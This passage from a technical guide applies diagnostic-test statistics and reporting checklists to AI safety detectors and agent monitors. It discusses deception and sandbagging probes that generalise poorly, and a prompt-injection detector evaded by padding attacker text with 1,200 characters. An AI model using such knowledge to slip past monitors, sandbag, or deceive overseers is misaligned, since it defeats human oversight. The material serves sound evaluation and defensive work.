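| 10% | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 5% | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 1 (no detector needed) | 0.10 |

Tans and colleagues count an LR− of 0.2 as useful in their review, but it meets only the one of these targets that needs no detector. LR− cannot be lower than one minus sensitivity, so an LR− of 0.01 requires a sensitivity of at least 99%, even if the detector raises no false alarms.

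### How the operating point decides

Changing a detector's threshold can change whether a flag or a clean result is stronger evidence. In this invented example, the scores of safe and unsafe outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart. The AUROC is 0.98 whichever threshold is used.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | LR+ | LR− | Expected information at a 1% base rate |
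|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46% | 464 | 0.54 | 0.029 bits |
| 1% | 75% | 75 | 0.25 | 0.038 bits |
| 6.7% | 93.3% | 14 | 0.07 | 0.032 bits |
| 20% | 98.5% | 4.9 | 0.02 | 0.021 bits |
| 50% | 99.9% | 2.0 | 0.003 | 0.010 bits |

A flag and a clean result are equally strong evidence at a false-positive rate of 6.7%, where sensitivity equals specificity. At stricter thresholds a flag is stronger evidence than a clean result, and the reverse is true at looser ones. Of these five thresholds, the one with a 1% false-positive rate provides the most information on average. Loosening the threshold makes each clean result stronger evidence that the output is safe, but most cleared outputs were safe anyway.

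Published detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate vary widely. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using 100 examples of each. Across 12 small models, the best method caught an average of 79.7% of harmful prompts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect deception and high-stakes conversations, in which the model's actions could have serious consequences. They then tested the probes on a different kind of data.

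| Detector, at a 1% false-positive rate | Sensitivity | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes probe, familiar data | 94.4% | 94 | 0.06 |
| Harmful-prompt probe, average of 12 models | 79.7% | 80 | 0.21 |
| Deployed safety classifier, harmful prompts | 30% | 30 | 0.71 |
| High-stakes probe, unfamiliar data | 7.3% | 7.3 | 0.94 |
| Deception probe, unfamiliar data | 3.3% | 3.3 | 0.98 |

In every row, a flag shifts the odds more than a clean result does, because no sensitivity reaches 99%. At a base rate of 1%, a clean result from the harmful-prompt probe lowers the probability to 0.21%. The operator learns almost nothing from a clean result from the deception probe, which lowers it only to 0.98%.

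The 3.3% comes from one of five deception probes that Bajwa and Poesio tested. The best probe caught 7.5% on the same data, for an LR− of 0.93. There were 398 deceptive and 398 honest examples, so the threshold depended on only about four honest ones. A larger test might change the sensitivity somewhat, but not enough to make a clean result useful. A reader could not have predicted this failure from the probes' AUROCs on familiar data, which were all at least 0.948.

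Changing the monitored model can also make a clean result weaker evidence of safety while barely affecting AUROC. Llorente-Saguer trained a simpler probe on the base version of Gemma 3 and applied it to a version modified to remove refusals. AUROC was still 0.900, but sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate was 10.0%, compared with 71.2% for a probe trained on the modified version. LR− was therefore 0.91 instead of 0.29.

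Even at a fixed threshold, a clean result can be good evidence against one kind of behaviour and poor evidence against another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a statistical check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately misrepresents itself on a test. The check looks for unusual patterns of answers, and its threshold is set so that it flags 10% of genuine models. It flagged 28 of 31 runs with targeted sandbagging but only 11 of 31 with uniform sandbagging, which gives an LR− of 0.11 for the targeted kind and 0.72 for the uniform kind. The check probably misses more uniform sandbagging because a model that shifts all its answers the same way looks like an ordinary model with a different overall score. The samples are small, but the gap is too wide for a single LR− to describe both kinds.

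Behaviour that adapts to a detector also weakens its clean results, because it makes misses more common than they were in testing.

### Several clean results on the same output

Operators often run several detectors and trust an output that all of them clear. If the detectors' errors are independent among safe outputs and among unsafe outputs, their likelihood ratios multiply, as they do for repeated flags. Three detectors with an LR− of 0.2 each then have a joint LR− of 0.008. At a base rate of 1%, an output that all three clear has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being unsafe.

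Shared misses limit how much a clean result from several detectors can lower the chance that an output is unsafe. The joint negative likelihood ratio (LR−) is the share of unsafe outputs that every detector clears, divided by the share of safe outputs that every detector clears. If three detectors all miss the same 10% of unsafe outputs, the numerator is at least 0.10. The denominator cannot exceed 1, so the joint LR− is also at least 0.10. If about 1% of all outputs are unsafe, then at least about 1 in 1,000 cleared outputs is unsafe.

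Adding detectors can make matters worse. Suppose each detector has a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.95, all of them miss the same 10% of unsafe outputs, and their other misses and their false alarms are independent.

| Number of detectors, all clean | Joint LR− if all misses are independent | Joint LR− if 10% of unsafe outputs escape every detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.121 |
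| 3 | 0.008 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.167 |

When detectors miss the same unsafe outputs, adding a second detector helps, but a third adds almost nothing. Unanimous clean results are weaker evidence of safety with ten detectors than with two, because at least one of the ten raises a false alarm on 40% of safe outputs, while all ten still miss the same 10% of unsafe outputs.

Treating a flag from any detector as a flag from the whole system also changes which result is stronger. One of these detectors alone has an LR+ of 16 and an LR− of 0.20, so its flag shifts the odds more than its clean result does. Three detectors with independent errors have a combined sensitivity of 99.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. The LR+ falls to 7, while a clean result becomes much stronger than one from a single detector and now shifts the odds more than a flag does.

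*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports diminishing returns from combining classifiers, although its alarms are for changes in the incoming data, not unsafe outputs. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, the best pair detected 48, and adding a third classifier did not increase the total. According to the paper, the combined false-alarm rate lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of all the rates. The tests did not lower the individual rates to compensate, so the results may overstate the benefit of combining classifiers.

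There is little direct evidence on how often AI safeguards miss the same outputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that security guidance recommends layering safeguards, but that no one in the security literature on language models has measured whether any two of them fail on different inputs.

Research on AI judges suggests that independence is a poor default assumption. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and that together the judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single judge. Choosing more accurate models or models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated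 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer, and Hossain and colleagues found strong dependence among accurate judges from different providers.

These figures can't simply be inserted into the formula for LR−. The number of effective judges describes how much an average of their verdicts varies, whereas a joint LR− depends on how often all the detectors miss the same unsafe output. For two detectors with a miss rate of m and a correlation of ρ between their misses, that share is

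m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two detectors each miss 19% of unsafe outputs (m = 0.19) and their misses have a correlation of 0.21 (ρ), both miss the same unsafe output 6.8% of the time, instead of the 3.6% expected under independence. The pair's joint LR− is then about 0.075 instead of 0.04. For three or more detectors, pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate how often all of them miss the same output. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors shared by most judges affect a consensus differently from errors concentrated in a smaller group.

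The most reliable method is to run all the detectors on the same labelled outputs and count the joint results. Benish does this with data on 1,057 patients, 18.0% of whom had a blood clot in a deep vein. A low score on a clinical index reduced the probability to 4.5%, a negative blood test reduced it to 5.2%, and the two together reduced it to 0.9%. Multiplying the separate likelihood ratios would have predicted 1.2%, so assuming independence slightly overestimated the probability of a clot.

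It erred in the other direction for patients with a high score on the index. Their probability was 47.2% before the blood test and 23.1% after a negative one. Multiplying the ratios would have predicted about 18%. A negative blood test had an LR− of 0.19 among patients with a low score and 0.34 among those with a high one. A detector's clean result may similarly be weaker evidence than its usual LR− suggests when another detector has already flagged the output.

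Evaluators need many unsafe outputs to measure how often detectors all miss the same one. To support a joint LR− below 0.008 for the three invented detectors, they would need to test about 440 unsafe outputs and find none missed by all three.

### One clean output and a clean audit

When an operator runs a detector on many outputs and gets no flags, the clean audit helps the operator judge how common unsafe outputs could still be. This differs from using a clean result on one output to judge whether that output is safe.

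Let u be the unsafe rate, s the detector's sensitivity and N the number of outputs. If the detector raises no false alarms, the chance of getting no flags is

(1 − u × s)^N

If a detector flags none of N outputs, the 95% upper limit on u, the fraction of outputs that are unsafe, is about 3 / (N × s), where s is the detector's sensitivity. This is the rule of three divided by sensitivity. With 10,000 outputs and a sensitivity of 0.5, the limit is about 0.0006, or 6 in 10,000.

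A clean result from this detector on a single output only halves the odds that the output is unsafe. The audit is much more informative because each result adds evidence about the same rate of unsafe outputs. If 1 in 1,000 outputs were unsafe, each would have a 99.95% chance of a clean result, and the chance that all 10,000 results would be clean would be under 1%.

The limit applies to the process that generated the outputs, not to the 10,000 outputs in the audit. If k of those 10,000 were unsafe, the detector would miss them all with probability 0.5^k. That is 6% for four unsafe outputs and 3% for five, so up to four could plausibly have gone unnoticed.

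The limit assumes no false alarms, but it also applies if reviewers check every flagged output and correctly find all of them safe. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 100 flags on 10,000 safe outputs, so getting none would suggest that it wasn't working. With this review, the harmful-prompt probe's sensitivity of 0.797 would give a limit of about 4 in 10,000, and the deception probe's sensitivity of 0.033 would give a limit of 91 in 10,000.

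The assumption about sensitivity matters much more. The value of 0.5 has to hold for the unsafe outputs the system actually produces, and it is an estimate. If it came from a test in which the detector caught 10 of 20 unsafe outputs, the true sensitivity could be as low as 0.30, which raises the limit to 10 in 10,000. The detector may also miss some kinds of unsafe output entirely. One that catches every blatant case and no subtle ones has an average sensitivity of 0.5 on an even mix of the two, but no number of clean results from it can put an upper limit on the rate of subtle cases.

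The calculation also assumes that the outputs are independent random draws from the setting of interest, so nearly identical responses to one prompt should again count as one. If the 10,000 outputs came from 500 prompts, counting this way would raise the limit from 0.06% to 1.2%. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) applies the same rule to audits that check whether a model saw test questions during training.

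Even when every assumption holds, the limit may be too high. At a rate of 6 in 10,000, a system that produces a million outputs a day could generate 600 unsafe ones. A single confirmed flag in the audit would raise the limit only to about 9.5 in 10,000, but it would prove that the system produces unsafe outputs, and no number of clean results could disprove that.

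## Writing the report: what to include

Most of the earlier calculations, including the limit from a clean audit, require a detector's error rates, the threshold that produced them and the number of unsafe outputs in the test. Papers on detectors often leave out at least one of these. Medical researchers found similar gaps in papers on diagnostic tests, and in 2003 a group of them published a checklist of what such papers should include.

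### The medical checklists

The checklist is called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Many concern methods, such as how the researchers found patients and whether they chose the cut-off for a positive result in advance. The items on results include a diagram of how many patients took part at each stage, the severity of disease in those who had it, the other conditions of those who didn't, the two-by-two table, and accuracy estimates with confidence intervals.

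STARD doesn't prescribe a statistic, so a paper can follow it without reporting a likelihood ratio, but readers can calculate one from the two-by-two table. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, prefer actual counts to percentages because authors' mistakes in calculating sensitivity and specificity "are not rare". One of their examples is a study of pain over speed bumps as a sign of appendicitis. Such pain occurred in 33 of the 34 patients with appendicitis and 21 of the 30 without. These counts give an LR+ of 1.4 and an LR− of 0.10. The 95% interval for LR− runs from 0.01 to 0.73 because only one patient with appendicitis had no such pain, so the absence of pain may be much weaker evidence against appendicitis than the estimate of 0.10 suggests.

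STARD-AI, which extends STARD to diagnostic tests that use AI, came out in *Nature Medicine* on 15 September 2025, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items. It keeps the two-by-two table and the intervals, and adds items about data and software. Authors must give the source of the dataset, the experience of the people who labelled it, the software version, and the sample sizes for training and testing. They must also say whether the target condition is distributed in the data as it would be in use, and how any external test set differs from the training data.

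Reviews that pool several studies have their own 27-item checklist, PRISMA-DTA. In *Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy*, Salameh, Bossuyt and colleagues (2020) ask reviewers to give the two-by-two table for every combination of test, reference standard and threshold in every study. Reviewers also have to name the unit of assessment, such as a patient or a single lesion, and describe how much the results vary between studies.

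### Adapting the items to detectors

*PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* separates the STARD items that suit any biomedical paper from those specific to tests, such as the test's intended use, the reference standard, the cut-off, blinding, missing results and confidence intervals. All the test-specific items listed here apply to detectors if you translate the terms.

| Medical term | Equivalent for a detector | What the report should state |
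|---|---|---|
| Patient | An output or a whole agent session | The unit, and how many prompts or tasks the units came from |
| Index test | The detector | Its version and, for an AI monitor, the model and prompt behind it |
| Target condition | Unsafe behaviour | The written definition, including how failed attacks count |
| Reference standard | The reference labels | Who or what assigned them, and how often two labellers agreed |
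| Severity of disease | Kinds of unsafe output, from blatant to subtle | How many of each kind, and the sensitivity for each |
| Alternative diagnoses | Kinds of safe output, including ones that look harmful | How many of each kind, and the false-positive rate for each |

The term "patient" needs the most change, because a single prompt can produce many similar outputs, whereas a patient usually supplies one row of data. Patients' age and sex have no direct equivalent, and the monitored model, language and subject matter are more useful background.

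In medicine, the reference standard is the best available method of finding out who has the disease. Evaluators of AI detectors may instead choose an AI judge because it is cheaper than human reviewers. Under STARD, authors should justify their choice of reference standard when alternatives exist, and evaluators could do this by comparing the judge with human reviewers on a sample of the same outputs. They should also say whether the labeller could see the detector's verdict, because Cohen and colleagues note that seeing it can inflate accuracy estimates.

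Some results are neither positive nor negative, and for certain medical tests these make up as many as 40% of the total. Similarly, an AI monitor gives no verdict when it refuses to answer or when the software cannot parse its answer. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 unsafe outputs, clears 5 and gives no verdict on the other 5. If its specificity is 0.90, dropping the missing verdicts gives an LR− of 0.06, while counting them as misses gives 0.11. A report should therefore give the number of missing verdicts for safe and unsafe outputs separately and say how the evaluators treated them.

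One STARD item covers the time between the test and the reference standard, because a patient may get better or worse in between. A saved output doesn't change, so evaluators can replace this item with the date and version of the monitored model. Neither STARD nor STARD-AI mentions evasion, but an attacker, unlike a tumour, can respond to a detector by rewriting a prompt until the detector clears the output. Evaluators should therefore add an item stating whether any of the unsafe cases came from someone trying to do this.

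The STARD group welcomes extensions of its checklist, and other fields have written their own guidelines. For example, *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* covers tests used in treating the inside of teeth and also requires the two-by-two table.

### Seven recommendations for agent monitors

Abbasi and colleagues end their study of hijacked agents with seven recommendations for evaluating detectors that work from records of an agent's actions. The table compares them with the medical checklists.

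| Recommendation | Closest medical item |
|---|---|
| 1. Report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold and average precision, at stated attack rates such as 1% to 10%, with intervals | Accuracy estimates with intervals, but not at several base rates |
| 2. Describe the safe cases behind every precision figure, and give error rates for each kind of safe case and each attack pattern | Distribution of severity and of alternative diagnoses, without separate error rates |
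| 3. Report the share of tool calls in the test whose tool appeared in training, and include a test with many new tools | STARD-AI's question about how external data differ from training data |
| 4. Fix thresholds without test data, report how they behave on each test set, and train detectors to cope with unknown tools | A statement of whether the threshold was chosen in advance |
| 5. Include a simple text classifier for comparison, and alter the features that an attacker controls | None |
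| 6. Pair each test on a new benchmark with a detector trained on that benchmark, and state how failed attacks are labelled | Definition of the reference standard's categories, but no paired test |
| 7. Test released and untrained monitors in the same way, including their own decision rules | None specific to such monitors, since STARD covers all tests |

The average precision in the first recommendation is precision at an assumed attack rate, averaged over all thresholds. At a 2% attack rate, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 has an average precision of 0.232, compared with about 0.02 for random guessing. Average precision, like AUROC, doesn't describe performance at any one threshold, so the recommendation also includes precision at a fixed threshold.

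Evaluators should calculate precision at each attack rate from the full test set. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks until the remaining ones made up the right share of the test set, which made the interval for average precision about two and a half times as wide.

The medical checklists mostly ask authors to describe what they did. For example, Cohen and colleagues say that the item on blinding is not a judgment about whether blinding is desirable. Several of Abbasi and colleagues' recommendations instead require extra experiments, which take more work but are more likely to expose a detector that has only learned the quirks of one benchmark.

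The seven recommendations don't mention the four counts, likelihood ratios, blinding, missing verdicts, sample size or registration. Abbasi and colleagues followed some of these practices. Before running AlignmentCheck, they registered their analysis plan by its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They predicted that the upper end of the interval for the monitor's precision at a 2% attack rate would stay below 0.5 on both benchmarks. With Claude, the upper end reached 0.59 on AgentDojo. The registration lets readers check that the prediction came before the result. Cohen and colleagues cite a survey of 351 medical test accuracy studies published in high-impact journals in 2012, of which only 15% had been registered.

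### A minimum report for one evaluation

The short form below combines the most useful items from these lists and is filled in for the invented detector. The counts come from the earlier two-by-two table, and the background details are also made up.

| Item | Entry | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and monitored model | Guard version 2, checking the March version of a chat model | Check whether the result still applies after an update |
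| Definition of "unsafe" | The response gives usable help with breaking into a computer system | Decide whether the test covers the behaviour they care about |
| Unit | One response, each to a different prompt | Compare false-positive rates and count independent cases |
| Sources of safe and unsafe cases | Random sample of one month's ordinary use, with no overlap with training data and no known attempts at evasion | Judge how closely the cases resemble their own |
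| Labelling | Two people who could not see the detector's verdict, and a third to settle disagreements | Judge how far labelling errors could distort the result |
| Threshold | A score of 0.5 or higher, fixed on other data before the test | Rule out a threshold that the evaluators fitted to the test data |
| Unsafe outputs | 90 flagged, 10 cleared, none without a verdict | Recalculate any statistic and pool the result with others |
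| Safe outputs | 990 flagged, 8,910 cleared, none without a verdict | Same as above |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.94) | Estimate how many unsafe outputs the detector will miss |
| Specificity | 0.90 (0.894 to 0.906) | Estimate how many false alarms it will raise |
| LR+ | 9 (8.2 to 9.8) | Work out the probability after a flag from their own base rate |
| LR− | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.20) | Do the same after a clean result |

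The last part of the form gives precision and alerts at several base rates, for readers who don't want to do the calculation.

| Assumed base rate | Alerts per 1,000 outputs | Precision | Unsafe outputs missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 101 | 0.9% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 108 | 8.3% | 1 |
| 5% | 140 | 32% | 5 |
| 10% | 180 | 50% | 10 |

An operator who knows only that the base rate is 1% or lower can still plan for 100 to 110 alerts per 1,000 outputs, since nearly all of them will be false alarms.

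Alert counts also help readers choose between detectors. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues' combined detector would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, while their neural network that reads the sequence of tools would raise 58. Of the 20 hijacked sessions, the combined detector would catch 15.4 on average and the neural network 13.6. The combined detector would require 145 more reviews to find about two more attacks.

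A developer could truthfully describe the invented detector as "90% accurate". This summary is much more useful:

> At a threshold fixed before the test, the detector flagged 90 of 100 unsafe responses and 990 of 9,900 safe ones. A flag multiplies the odds that a response is unsafe by 9 (95% interval 8.2 to 9.8), and a clean result multiplies them by 0.11 (0.06 to 0.20). If 1% of responses are unsafe, the detector flags about 108 of every 1,000 responses, 9 of them correctly, and misses one unsafe response.

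If there is room for only one sentence, it should be the first, because a reader can calculate the rest from it.

### What a pooled report adds

A pooled report should include the form for each evaluation, as well as the following:

- how the reviewers searched, and how many evaluations they left out for each reason
- how they grouped the evaluations, and whether they decided this before seeing the results
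- their ratings of each evaluation's risk of bias, from a tool such as QUADAS-2
- which evaluations share a dataset or a developer
- the statistical model, including any simplification they made because the full model could not be fitted
- pooled sensitivity and specificity, the likelihood ratios calculated from them, and both confidence and prediction intervals
- any evaluations that they know of but could not get results for

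PRISMA-DTA requires most of these. It omits two items on publication bias that are in the general PRISMA checklist, because researchers don't know what keeps studies of diagnostic tests from being published and the suitable statistical test often fails to detect the bias. Salameh and colleagues instead recommend listing the studies whose results are unavailable.

A report that gives pooled likelihood ratios should also give sensitivity and specificity. When Cochrane was planning its reviews of diagnostic tests, the proposers of a "Bayes' Library" wanted a database of pooled likelihood ratios and of disease probabilities before testing, according to *Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* (Leeflang, Deeks and colleagues, 2013). At a meeting in Freiburg, the experts agreed instead on methods that use sensitivity and specificity.

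For the ten invented evaluations pooled earlier, the result could read: "Pooled sensitivity was 84% and specificity 95%, giving an LR+ of 16.8 (8.3 to 34) and an LR− of 0.17 (0.10 to 0.27). In a new evaluation, sensitivity could be anywhere from 42% to 97%, and specificity from 61% to 99.6%."

### Objections to fuller reporting

Most of the form takes minutes to fill in, because evaluators who have calculated accuracy already have the labels and verdicts that make up the four counts, and they know what threshold they used. Adding a second labeller, collecting more unsafe outputs and reporting separate results for each kind of case take more work. A small team without the resources to do these can say so on the form.

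Authors may ignore a voluntary checklist, which is a bigger practical problem. Bossuyt and colleagues report in their 2015 update that papers covered only 1.4 more items on average after the first version of STARD appeared. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of emergency ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and only five cited STARD in their methods.

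Making the checklist compulsory may help. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use* compares articles in the journal *Radiology* from before and after it required STARD. The share that described how patients were sampled rose from 56% of 39 articles to 93% of 27. Reporting could have improved for other reasons over those four years, but conferences and benchmark maintainers who want the four counts would probably get them more often by requiring them than by recommending them.

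Developers may also worry that a detailed report will help attackers. Attackers can learn little from the overall counts about how to get past a detector. Reporting sensitivity for each attack pattern is more dangerous, because it shows them which pattern to use. Abbasi and colleagues published a weakness of this kind. When they added 1,200 characters to the text containing the attacker's instructions, the share of attacks that their combined detector caught fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They argued that publishing this was justified because the detectors were simple, attackers already control the length of the text, and evaluators need to test for this weakness. They did not check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled the agent.

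That reasoning is weaker for a detector that protects a real product. Its developer could publish the overall results and show the breakdown by attack pattern only to outside auditors. The exact threshold can also stay private, as long as the report gives the error rates it produced and states when the developer chose it. STARD-AI allows this kind of compromise, since authors following it describe any restrictions on data and code and state whether outputs are stored and auditable. The public report should still list which results the developer is withholding, so that readers can distinguish them from tests that nobody ran.

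A third concern is false precision, because a 95% interval around a likelihood ratio covers only chance variation in the sample. For Abbasi and colleagues' combined detector, the interval for precision at a 2% attack rate ran from 6.7% to 8.8%, but testing it on only ordinary or only difficult safe sessions, as in the earlier comparison, moves the estimate well outside that range. Leaving out the interval would not make the estimate more reliable, and an accuracy figure reported alone has the same problem. Reporting results separately for each kind of safe case shows readers how much the estimate depends on the choice of cases.

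When a count is zero, reports can also avoid overclaiming by showing how uncertain the estimate is. Abbasi and colleagues' text classifier raised no false alarms on 825 safe sessions, so its estimated precision was 100%. They also reported a lower limit of 77.1% for a 2% attack rate.

People who choose detectors often want one number to rank them by, but they first have to decide what the detector is for. Under PRISMA-DTA, reviewers should state a test's intended role and, where applicable, justify a minimum acceptable accuracy. In an example from Salameh and colleagues, a review of a type of CT scan for identifying kidney stones required a specificity of at least 0.95 but set no minimum sensitivity, because patients with a false negative would get the standard treatment anyway.

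A leaderboard could likewise set a limit on alerts and rank the detectors that stay within it by how many unsafe outputs they miss. At a base rate of 1% and a limit of 50 alerts per 1,000 outputs, only detector B from the earlier comparison qualifies. With a limit of 200, detector A qualifies too and ranks first because it misses fewer unsafe outputs. The leaderboard would need to print the limit and the base rate next to the ranking, since changing either can change which detector ranks first.
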